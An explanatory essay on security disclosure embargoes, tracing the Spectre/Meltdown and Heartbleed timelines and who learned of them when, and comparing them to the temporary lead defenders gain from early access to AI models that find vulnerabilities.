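# Security disclosure embargoes as precedents for using AI lead time defensively

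## What is a disclosure embargo, and how does it resemble a lead in AI capability?

A disclosure embargo is an agreed period during which people who know of a vulnerability in software or hardware keep it secret, so that the product's maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the design forbids, such as read another user's files. Most embargoed vulnerabilities get little attention outside the security field. The best-known exceptions are Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that much of the web relied on, which became public in April 2014, and Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in modern processors, which became public in January 2018.

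In 2026, people who work on AI policy also became interested in disclosure embargoes. The strongest AI models can now find vulnerabilities in large numbers, and for some months after such a model appears, only customers its developer approves can use it. During those months, defenders can have a capability that attackers generally lack, much as an embargo gives them knowledge that attackers lack. There have been a great many embargoes and very few AI leads of this kind, so the record of embargoes is probably the best evidence of how defenders use a temporary advantage.

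### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In an invented case, a free program for unpacking compressed files is built into mail servers, phones and hospital scanners. Early in March, a researcher notices that the program reads the size of each file's contents from a number stored in the file, and uses that number without checking it. If the number is false, the file can make the program run commands that the machine's owner never gave. She confirms this by writing a few lines of code that do it. Working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability is called an exploit.

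She could post all this online the same evening, but she writes privately to the vendor, the term for whoever produces and fixes a product. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the vendor is the group of maintainers, here four volunteers. She and the maintainers agree that everything will be published on 1 June. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later, by agreement or at a deadline. The embargo is the period between her report and 1 June.

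The volunteers spend the first days confirming that she is right and deciding what other work to drop. Then they write a patch, a change to the software that removes or blocks the vulnerability, and test it at length, because a bad patch could break every product that contains the program. A phone maker with its own copy of the code also needs the patch and would like it before 1 June, but telling more people makes a leak more likely. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Manion (2018) called disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem" and disclosure among many vendors an unsolved one. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps them agree on dates.

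On 1 June the volunteers release the patch and the researcher publishes her account. Hardly any system is safer that day than it was in March, although the matter looks closed to anyone who follows the news. Patch coverage, the share of affected systems that have the patch at a given date, starts near zero. It rises as companies test and install the update and phones download it overnight. Hospital technicians have to wait for word from the scanner's manufacturer, and some machines never get the patch.

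Practitioners have said for years that the work continues after a vendor writes a fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the vendor's update as often only a step in the middle of the process. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used products, said more bluntly that finding and fixing a bug does not make users any more secure until they install the fix.

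### The secret period and the patch gap

An embargo covers the time before a flaw is published, when the danger is that somebody outside the agreement knows about it. A participant may leak it, or a stranger may find it independently, which is called rediscovery. In *Disclosure Timing*, CERT/CC warns that every embargo is contingent for this reason. The agreement binds the finder and the vendor but not an attacker, who can act on a discovery at any time.

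The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on a given system. It may last an hour for a web browser that updates itself, while a forgotten server may never be patched. During the gap, attackers no longer need to discover the flaw themselves, because the differences between the old and patched versions of the program point to it. Project Zero (2019) took the view that a public patch to source code usually amounts to disclosure, even if nobody has marked it as a security fix.

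So the secret effectively ends when the patch is published, whatever date the parties have set for the write-up. If the four volunteers had put their change into the public code on 20 May without explaining its purpose, an attacker watching the code could have found the flaw twelve days before the agreed date.

Identifying a flaw from its patch used to take skill and some time. Vendors counted on that time, but they can count on much less of it now. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) considers zero delay between patch and exploitation a reasonable, if imperfect, model of how attackers behave with AI help. This is one reason Project Zero is shortening its deadlines.

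### Where the practice came from

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, but for years afterwards there was no settled rule about what someone who found a vulnerability owed to the vendor or the public. In 1993 the Bugtraq mailing list opened for discussing vulnerabilities in full detail, a practice that became known as "full disclosure". *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of the period, describes negotiating full disclosure as one of the ways hackers of the 1990s turned themselves into employable security experts.

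Supporters of publishing every flaw doubted that flaws could be kept secret. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999), a defence of full publication by a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, made two objections to private reporting. One was that attackers may already know about a flaw when it is reported, and sometimes hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor hears of it. The other was that exploits had repeatedly surfaced between the private report and the patch, through leaks or independent discovery. On this view, it was better to know about an unpatched flaw than to be exposed to it without knowing.

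Both objections have lasted, but Rauch's evidence for the benefits of publication was weaker. He credited open discussion with reducing new exploits of buffer overruns, a common programming error, to very few, but fifteen years later Heartbleed came from a closely related error.

Opponents of full disclosure thought that publishing flaws mostly helped attackers who could never have found them on their own. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reported a speech in which Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, said that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools that others wrote. Vendors also had a grievance, as a Bulgarian researcher had published a flaw in Microsoft's browser that same week after giving the company 24 hours' notice. In defense of disclosure, Elias Levy of SecurityFocus told Lemos that some vendors would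 not fix a problem until someone proved it was exploitable.

The quarrel led to a compromise with a deadline. Under a policy that took effect on 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) undertook to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would not distribute exploits. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Part of CERT/CC's reasoning was that people who found flaws and had no responsible route to publication felt they had to go public to force the vendor to act.

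Project Zero, which finds and reports flaws, reached the same conclusion. Its researchers had let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed for more than a decade, and Project Zero recalled that many fixes took over six months and some never came. From 2014 the team gave vendors 90 days. Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, calling it a middle ground between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a large buyer and reporter of flaws. By 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within the deadline, according to Willis. This is good evidence that deadlines lead vendors to write patches faster, but the figure doesn't measure whether those patches were installed.

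### Closed models, open weights and the comparison

An AI model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. This has advantages such as privacy, low cost and independence from the developer's later decisions, but nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Nobody can monitor the copies on private machines, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Nobody can recall a published vulnerability either, which is one reason people in security find the AI case familiar.

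The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI calls this lag "a preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

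*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) borrows the phrase "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It argues that defenders will waste this time unless someone turns access into tools they can use. The title refers to Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees explicitly draw the parallel with coordinated disclosure. They want public rules, rather than each developer's private judgement, to determine who gets early access to such models, just as public rules now determine who is told about a security flaw.

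*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most exact comparison between embargoes and AI lead time. It says embargoes work when attackers do not yet know the flaw, vendors can patch it before others rediscover it, and most systems can update before attackers turn the patch into an exploit. It argues that AI weakens all three conditions, and that a developer can restore defenders' head start by giving them a new model first. It models this choice as a game in which the developer decides how many weeks to keep the model from attackers.

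A simple calculation with their numbers shows how a lead in AI capability helps the defender. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Each step succeeds in a given week with some probability *p*, so it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. If both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, the defender's probabilities are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37, which makes about ten weeks including one more week to ship. The attacker's are 0.31 and 0.26, which makes about seven weeks, so the exploit is ready before the patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, those probabilities drop to 0.22 and 0.14. The exploit then takes nearly twelve weeks, and the patch ships first.

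That lead is smaller than it looks, because in the same model full installation takes nine more weeks regardless of what AI anyone has. On these averages, fewer than one system in five has the patch when the exploit is ready. The probabilities are also uncertain, since Landolt and colleagues got them from five AI personas that estimated them from benchmark results. They illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

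### Three tests for a defensive window

If the argument is right, a window is useful only when several conditions hold at once, and each can be checked in past cases. The first is that the secret held, meaning attackers did not get the knowledge (or, with AI, the capability) before the window was due to close. The second is that people who could use the time knew about the problem, since a system's owner who hears nothing gains nothing until a patch arrives. The third is that systems were fixed, which can be measured by how many had the patch installed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, similarly argues that anyone who says restriction gains time should name the populations it affects and state what protection can reach them and when.

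The two famous embargoes differed greatly in length. Google told the OpenSSL project about Heartbleed on 1 April 2014, at least 11 days after finding it, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. The project published its advisory on 7 April, six days after the report and a little over two weeks after the discovery. For Spectre and Meltdown, Project Zero set aside its own 90-day limit, and 216 days, about seven months, passed between report and publication. Both secrets came out early. Heartbleed's advisory appeared two days before the planned date of 9 April, which a developer of Debian, a free operating system, gave in a timeline on the oss-sec mailing list. Spectre and Meltdown were published a week ahead of schedule, by Manion's account.

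## What happened during the Spectre and Meltdown embargo?

A modern processor works much faster than memory can supply it with data. Instead of waiting, it predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early, which engineers call speculative execution. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small store of very fast memory. Cached data comes back sooner, as Communications of the ACM explained, so a malicious program can time its own requests to infer secrets it has no permission to read, such as passwords and encryption keys. For nearly twenty years, chip designers had mostly assumed that discarded speculative work was harmless. Meltdown exposed the memory of the kernel, the core of an operating system. Spectre caused other programs to run speculative steps that leaked their own data.

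The flaw lay in the processors' design, so nobody could remove it from chips already sold. Manion told the Senate that eliminating most of the vulnerabilities entirely would require new hardware. Until then, several industries had to block attacks on existing chips. Chip makers could change some of a processor's behaviour through microcode, replaceable low-level instructions inside the chip, but many owners get new microcode only when their computer's manufacturer includes it in a firmware update. Makers of operating systems had to move kernel memory out of the reach of ordinary programs. Browser makers had to act because a web page can run code on a visitor's machine. Cloud companies faced the greatest danger because they rent one physical machine to several customers, any of whom might read the others' data. A full defence generally combined new microcode with new software, so a company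 that finished its share early still had to wait for others.

### From three companies to thousands of people

Jann Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, found the flaws in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). On 1 June he reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs run nearly all personal computers, servers and phones. He already had exploits that worked against real software on a few Intel and AMD processor models (Horn, 2018).

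Horn left the three companies to decide who else needed to know. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre secret* (2018), the fullest account of the episode, quotes his email, in which he asked them not to share information unnecessarily and said he had not told other parts of Google. But the chip makers assumed that he had. Google's incident response team heard nothing until mid-July, 45 days after the report, according to its engineer Matt Linton, who spoke on a panel covered in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018).

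Each chip maker decided for itself whom to tell. Arm sells designs, and some of its customers use them to develop their own processors. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), the statement of Arm's chief marketing officer to the Senate, Arm told those customers within ten days because only they could check their chips. Customers who manufacture Arm's finished designs learned of the flaws in January 2018, when Arm had fixes to give them.

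Intel did most of the coordinating. The best account from outside the company is *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), by a maintainer of the Linux kernel. Linux is the free operating system that runs most cloud servers. By his timeline, Microsoft and Apple learned of the flaws in August, and the message about Linux was "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". In September Intel told Red Hat, SUSE and other companies that package Linux for customers, but it assigned a separate team to each and did not let them talk to one another. But Red Hat's Christopher Robinson told the panel that his team had no official notice until the end of November. A few engineers may have known before Red Hat was formally told.

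Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline ran out on 30 August. Google extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to AMD's reply to Congress, as summarised in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. The final date matched Microsoft's monthly patch release.

The work seems to have gone slowly until the autumn. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, complained that some of his colleagues had not heard even a rumour before 25 October, in a talk reported in Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response*. Browsers became part of the effort only in late October, nearly five months after Horn's report, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had an exploit that worked through a browser. Linton said "we were all afraid to talk to one another" before the chip makers, the researchers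 and a few large vendors finally met in person early in November. At that meeting, Google's Paul Turner walked Microsoft and others through Retpoline, a programming technique that blocks one form of Spectre.

On 29 November, Intel sent computer manufacturers a confidential memo saying the flaws would be made public on 9 January, which left them six weeks to prepare (The Register, *Intel alerted computer makers to chip flaws on Nov 29*, 2018).

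Other researchers then began to report the same flaw independently. Thomas Prescher of Cyberus Technology, a German security firm, got an attack working in November, and a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria got one working on 3 December. Both groups wrote to Intel and waited more than a week for a reply. On 13 December, Intel told them that others had found the flaw first. Counting Spectre, the Graz researchers were the fourth team to report this kind of attack within months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018).

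Paul Kocher, who had found Spectre independently, told Wired that the overlapping discoveries were "a crazy coincidence". Anders Fogh, a malware researcher who had published his own failed attempt at a Meltdown-style attack in July 2017, was less surprised. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he compared research on processors to mapping an unknown country, where everyone starts from the same published map and so tends to take the same paths. This explanation fits the facts better than coincidence does, since Prescher had started from Fogh's blog post and Fogh had pitched the idea to the Graz team in person in March 2017. All these researchers reported their findings to Intel, but people who would not have done so could read the same published work.

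### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers make changes in public, which was a problem for those inside the embargo. By luck, the Graz team had published KAISER in mid-2017, a set of patches that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The team meant it to stop a much less serious leak and did not know that it would also block Meltdown. Companies inside the embargo could therefore develop the Meltdown fix in the open, as though they cared only about the lesser leak.

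Engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft helped to bring about one of the rediscoveries by putting visibly great effort into KAISER without always explaining why. According to Daniel Gruss of the Graz team, Amazon found that a patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, and still argued that every Linux user should have it. Accepting such a slowdown made no sense for the small problem that KAISER was supposed to solve. Gruss and his colleagues concluded that the companies must be hiding a bigger attack, and went looking for it.

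Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, a news site for Linux developers, also noticed. On 20 December he wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) that the changes looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". He would have expected developers to spend years debating a change that was so fundamental and hurt performance so much. Instead, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its kernel, had accepted part of it at a stage normally reserved for important fixes. Torvalds merged the rest ten days after Corbet's article.

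By then, readers of LWN knew that something was wrong with how processors protected the kernel, but they didn't know what the flaw was. On 26 December, Lendacky (2017), in *[PATCH] x86/cpu, x86/pti*, an AMD engineer, asked the kernel developers to exclude AMD's chips from the new patch, which slowed down every processor it applied to. He explained on the public mailing list that the chips were not vulnerable to Meltdown because AMD's design blocks forbidden access to memory, "including speculative references". The request was reasonable, but mentioning speculative references showed readers where to look for the flaw. Chris Williams of The Register told The Verge that this "was the trigger".

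With that clue, people could fill in much of the rest from published research. On 2 January, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) put together the patches, Lendacky's message and Fogh's blog post. Williams defended publishing a week before the planned date by arguing that anyone able to exploit the flaw could have worked it out already, which was probably true. The next morning, eight days after Lendacky's message, a doctoral student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who had signed no agreement and was guided by the rumours posted a picture of a working exploit on Twitter. Google told the participants that the embargo would end at 2 p.m. Pacific time that day, 3 January, six days early.

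### Who knew and who did not

Three weeks later, leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to seven companies that had known about the flaws during the embargo: Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had imposed the embargo and whether anyone had considered its effect on those outside it. None of the seven had notified CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

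Intel (2018) gave the fullest defence. It wrote that it had told only companies that could help develop or install the fixes, and that telling others would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the patches. It judged the risk to industrial control systems, such as those in power plants, to be low because most of them do not run unfamiliar code. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first.

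Intel's argument is sound if the only use of early notice is to write or install patches. CERT/CC doesn't write patches for processors, but many people rely on its advice, and its first public notice listed replacing the processor as the only solution. This was technically correct but of no use to someone responsible for ten thousand machines. A few days later, CERT/CC changed its advice to installing the patches. Will Dormann, one of its analysts, told The Verge that earlier notice would have let his team write a more accurate document.

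It was also unclear which companies were responsible for telling governments. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that Project Zero leaves that decision to the firms whose products are at fault. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* reports that John Thune, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told a July 2018 hearing that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January. Thune nonetheless described the government as learning of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel declined to send a witness to the hearing. Arm admitted that it had told no US officials, but it had since changed its practice and briefed the Department of Homeland Security in advance about a fourth variant of the flaws.

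The hearing drew most attention for what Chinese companies had known. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Intel first notified a small group of customers, including the Chinese firms Alibaba and Lenovo, while Homeland Security was not told. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reported Thune's statement that his committee had confirmed that Huawei, another Chinese company, also knew before publication. Intel itself wrote that US-CERT first heard on 3 January, so the claim that Chinese companies knew before that agency is well supported.

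It is much less certain that the Chinese government knew. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reports that witnesses told the senators the companies had likely passed the information on, but the witnesses inferred this from how such companies relate to Beijing. The order in which parties were told also does not suggest that anyone favoured China. Intel's rule was to tell those who could install fixes. This covered Lenovo, which builds computers, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud, but not the US government. Manion thought it would be very difficult in practice to keep foreign organisations out of a repair on this scale.

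US officials would have had little warning even without the leak. Intel had not begun its briefings by 3 January, less than a week before the planned disclosure. Manion pointed out that Microsoft has a programme that gives approved governments five days' notice of vulnerabilities, but the leak came six days early, before that notice would have been due.

Among businesses, notice depended largely on size. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had months to prepare their clouds. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a panel of free-software developers, where Katie McLaughlin said that her employer, the small hosting company Divio, learned of the flaws when everyone else did. Divio kept its customers' sites up by making them read-only, and three weeks later it was still running an operating system without all the fixes. Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft said on the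 same panel that an "exclusive club" had received the information and that nobody could tell where its boundaries were. Corbet worried that such clubs give the largest cloud providers a commercial advantage, because customers who want early protection have a reason to leave the small ones.

FreeBSD, a free operating system, got about eleven days' notice, starting around Christmas. Benno Rice, one of its developers, thought the hardware companies had panicked about leaks rather than acted out of malice. He thought such panic hurts a community project more than a business because the project has no contracts with the companies.

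Even people who were told about the flaws during the embargo often could not use what they knew. According to a talk by Kroah-Hartman, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*, Intel never told Oracle, which also sells a version of Linux, and kept SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical apart, so each developed a different fix. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, the kernel developer Lutomirski (2018) counts only a handful of independent kernel developers who learned of the flaws in good time, and says they had no channel to the people preparing patches at the Linux companies.

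| Who | When they learned | Days before publication | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 | Horn |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | About 170 | TechTarget |
| Microsoft and Apple | August | 125 to 155 | Gleixner |
| Red Hat | September, or end of November | About 110, or about 35 | Gleixner; TechTarget |
| Computer makers sent Intel's memo | 29 November | 35 | The Register |
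| Linux maintainers for Intel and AMD chips (Spectre) | 21 December | 13 | Gleixner |
| FreeBSD | Around Christmas | About 11 | Edge |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | 0 | Intel |

### What the seven months bought

The embargo worked best where one company controlled many machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all patching their data centres in the week of the announcement, according to Fortune (2018), though the leak made them hurry. These patches protected millions of people who didn't have to install anything themselves. They were probably the most valuable result of the seven months, because Manion considered shared clouds the systems most at risk.

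Other platforms were also fairly well prepared for Meltdown. Apple had included a fix since macOS 10.13.2, according to The Register's update of 3 January. Microsoft had patches for its supported versions of Windows, and Linux had a patch descended from KAISER. In TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*, Craig Young of the security firm Tripwire said that the disclosure had not gone smoothly but that most high-risk platforms already had patches.

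Linux, however, was not ready for Spectre when the embargo broke. Intel had described the flaw to the kernel's maintainers for Intel and AMD chips on 21 December, which gave them 13 of the embargo's 216 days. There were three competing sets of patches, which Gleixner called "All broken". Google's Retpoline code was meant to appear with the announcement but came out a day late. The developers could not settle which approach was right because they lacked basic facts about the processors. One frustrated maintainer sent Intel a list of questions and demanded a yes or no to each. After ten days, one developer judged that the main targets were covered and told his exhausted colleagues to take a weekend off.

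Several finished patches also caused harm, and Manion gave the Senate examples. Windows updates stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting. The first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine, which was worse than Meltdown itself. Some antivirus programs stopped working because they depended on the way Windows used to arrange memory. Microsoft told Congress that it had warned several antivirus makers in advance, but others were unprepared, and their products kept crucial patches from installing. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that the updates crashed some State Department staff's computers.

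Intel's microcode was the most serious failure, since part of the defence against Spectre depended on it. The first version made some computers reboot without warning, and Intel had to tell customers to stop installing it. Microsoft's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices*, written after mid-February and more than eight months after Horn's report, still described microcode updates as "not yet broadly available". The leak explains little of this, because the microcode problems lasted for weeks and six more days of testing might have caught only a bug or two.

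Even patches that worked correctly slowed computers down, because they made processors do more work. The Register reported early estimates of a 5 to 30% slowdown, and one test of a popular database showed a slowdown of 17 to 23%. Intel said that the average user would not notice much. These accounts could both be true, because the slowdown depended heavily on what a machine was doing. Manion told senators that busy servers slowed significantly and that their owners might need to buy more of them. He also advised people to think carefully before installing the updates. Home users might gain little from them, and he thought that operators of industrial control systems should install nothing without significant testing.

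There are no good public data on how many machines had the patches in the following months. The most publicized figure was Intel's promise, in the first week of January, that 90% of its processors from the previous five years would be secure within days. But Intel sells components and, as it told Congress, depends on its customers to get updates to users. The 90% therefore describes how many processors would have an update available, not how many would have it installed, and much of the microcode turned out to be faulty. In February Microsoft gave companies a tool to check their own computers, but this produced no public total. At the July hearing Senator Maggie Hassan was still asking how many government computers remained vulnerable.

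Part of the difficulty is technical, because an attacker must already be running code on a machine to use these flaws. Researchers therefore could not count the vulnerable systems by scanning the internet, as they did for Heartbleed. Attacks are equally hard to count. Intel said it had seen no sign that anyone exploited the flaws before publication, but Arm told the Senate it had no way to detect whether anyone had.

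### Was the embargo a success?

Many of the people involved were impressed that the secret lasted so long. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response, called it "honestly shocking", given that thousands of people were working on the problem. Kees Cook, who works on Linux security at Google, thought the embargo itself had gone relatively well and that the real failure was in choosing whom to notify. He asked what would have happened if the news had broken in July, months before any fix was ready. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosure, told The Verge that the process was "probably the best that could have been done". Manion also judged it "reasonably successful", although he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. He would have told more vendors and accepted the extra risk of a leak, and he doubted that such a big secret could survive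 a long embargo anyway.

The critics' strongest evidence came from Linux. Its developers spent about two months on the Meltdown fix in public, where anyone could review it, and had it ready by disclosure day. Companies worked on Spectre separately and in private, and their patches failed. The comparison is imperfect because Spectre was harder to fix and had no cover story. Corbet and Cook agreed on the LWN panel that a public patch mentioning speculative execution would have revealed the flaw. But Intel could have let the Linux companies talk to each other and told the maintainers earlier without publishing anything. Vendors and kernel developers did work together on the next three processor flaws, and Gleixner called the experience "almost business as usual". The kernel community later made this collaboration a formal procedure for handling secret hardware flaws.

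Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the same panel, made a more radical objection. He thought governments with good intelligence services had probably learned of the flaws as early as the insiders, by watching the channels the companies used. If so, the embargo mainly kept the flaws secret from ordinary criminals and other defenders, and working in the open would have served everyone better. Huang offered no evidence, and neither did Corbet when he mentioned rumours that the flaws had been for sale before publication. Cook's worry about a leak in July is therefore more persuasive, because cloud services would have had no protection for months.

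Even if nothing had leaked and the embargo had run until 9 January, the Linux maintainers would have had 19 of the embargo's 222 days to deal with Spectre.

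## What happened with Heartbleed, and how many servers were fixed?

When a browser shows a padlock, it is exchanging encrypted messages with the website. In 2014 a large share of web servers used OpenSSL to do this, including most of those running Apache and Nginx, the two most popular server programs. Heartbeat, a minor feature of the encryption standard, lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

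OpenSSL did not check a message's stated length against its actual length. If anyone sent a very short message and said it was 64 kilobytes long, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next to the message in memory, which could include passwords and other people's data. The sender could not choose which part of memory came back, but could send as many requests as they liked, and OpenSSL did not log them. The patch added a simple length check.

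The leaked data could also include the server's private key, a secret number that a website uses to prove its identity. A certificate, signed by a company that browsers trust, shows which key belongs to which site. Anyone who copies the private key can pose as the site until the certificate expires or its issuer cancels it. At first nobody was sure that Heartbleed could expose keys in practice. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, challenged the public to steal one and reported that someone succeeded within a few hours.

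The faulty code had been in public releases of OpenSSL, where anyone could read it, since March 2012. Two teams later found the flaw within two weeks of each other.

### From Google's discovery to publication

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed by 21 March 2014, the date on Google's patch. Google would not say exactly when he found it, and sources at the company told the Illawarra Mercury only that it was no earlier than 1 March. Google fixed its own servers before telling the OpenSSL project on 1 April. Mark Cox of OpenSSL recalled that Google said it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", without naming them.

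Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw while improving its testing tools. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the most thorough study of the episode, gives the date as 2 April. But Eronen (2014), who worked at Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI), wrote on the oss-security mailing list that as far as he knew, the firm found it at about 9:30 a.m. on 3 April and reported it to his agency five hours later. His date is probably right, since his agency received the report. The agency spent the next few days reproducing the flaw and preparing to warn vendors. Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, as Solar Designer (2014), a pseudonymous developer, pointed out on the list.

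OpenSSL did not tell any of the companies that package Linux until late on Sunday 6 April, US time, when it informed Red Hat. Early the next morning in Europe, Red Hat wrote to a private mailing list for makers of free operating systems. It gave no details but offered them to anyone who asked. Seifried (2014), of Red Hat's security team, confirmed that the plan was to publish on 9 April and give everyone two days to prepare.

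The plan lasted less than a day. At about 15:30 UTC on Monday, NCSC-FI told OpenSSL about Codenomicon's discovery, and OpenSSL went public about two hours later. Debian developer Yves-Alexis Perez puts the advisory at 17:27 in his timeline, but Durumeric and colleagues put the corrected version at 17:49 and the advisory at 20:37. By 19:00, according to Perez, Cloudflare had published a blog post and Codenomicon had opened its website.

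Seifried assumed that two independent reports had persuaded OpenSSL that attackers might also know about the flaw. The Verge's *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?* adds that OpenSSL did not know how the Finnish agency had heard of the flaw, so it had to assume the flaw was no longer secret. A Codenomicon employee wrote on Twitter that the plan had leaked, but he did not know where. A second discovery would explain the events without a leak. Eronen thought OpenSSL should have waited longer to announce the flaw so that many websites could patch first.

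### Who told Cloudflare?

In Cloudflare's post, *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, Sullivan thanked unnamed partners, called the episode a success for responsible disclosure and wrote that the company had fixed the flaw a week earlier. The post irritated people who were spending that night patching servers.

Seifried believed that Codenomicon or NCSC-FI had told Cloudflare. Perez (2014) replied that this did not fit the dates, and Eronen later said that Codenomicon had told only his agency, which had given the details only to OpenSSL. Danen (2014), another Red Hat engineer, wrote that OpenSSL had not told Cloudflare either. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told eWeek that the news came from researchers involved in discovering the bug. The Verge reported that a Cloudflare engineer got an urgent message from a friend, who explained the flaw only after they had set up an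 encrypted channel and a non-disclosure agreement.

Cloudflare patched its servers on 31 March, the day before OpenSSL heard of the flaw and about three days before Codenomicon found it. Cloudflare's warning therefore almost certainly came from someone at Google, or someone Google had told. Google declined to say whom it had warned.

Akamai, which delivers pages for other companies' websites, first said that the OpenSSL team had told it about Heartbleed. The team denied this, and Akamai then said it was someone in the "OpenSSL community". Facebook would not say who had told it, or when.

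| Who | When they knew | Days before publication | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | By 21 March | At least 17 | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Cloudflare | By 31 March | At least 7 | Durumeric and colleagues |
| OpenSSL | 1 April | 6 | Illawarra Mercury |
| Codenomicon and NCSC-FI | 3 April | 4 | Eronen |
| Akamai | By 4 April | At least 3 | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Facebook | Before publication | Unknown | Illawarra Mercury |
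| Red Hat, SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD, ALT Linux | 6 or 7 April | Less than 1 | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Amazon Web Services, Yahoo | 7 April | 0 | Illawarra Mercury |
| Cisco, Juniper, Ubuntu, Gentoo | 7 April | 0 | Durumeric and colleagues |

The Verge reports that even some of Google's smaller services were unprepared for the news, because the company's engineers had not risked telling every department.

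### Should content networks have heard first?

Cloudflare and Akamai are content networks, which store and deliver pages for many websites. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told The Verge that such networks needed a head start because someone could steal a server's private key without its owner ever knowing. A content network can also fix all its customers' sites at once. Every site that used Cloudflare for encryption had the patch before the public knew about the flaw.

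John Edgar of DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers, told eWeek that the disclosure was "absolutely atrocious". His staff had to scramble on the Monday, as did Amazon's, while a few other companies had been safe for days. He accepted that nobody could put the whole internet under a non-disclosure agreement, but he thought more service providers should have been told in advance. He also accused Codenomicon of using the flaw for publicity. Codenomicon replied that it had written its web page to help with the warnings and put it online only after others had published. The firm had no part in Cloudflare's early notice, though its website may have been good marketing.

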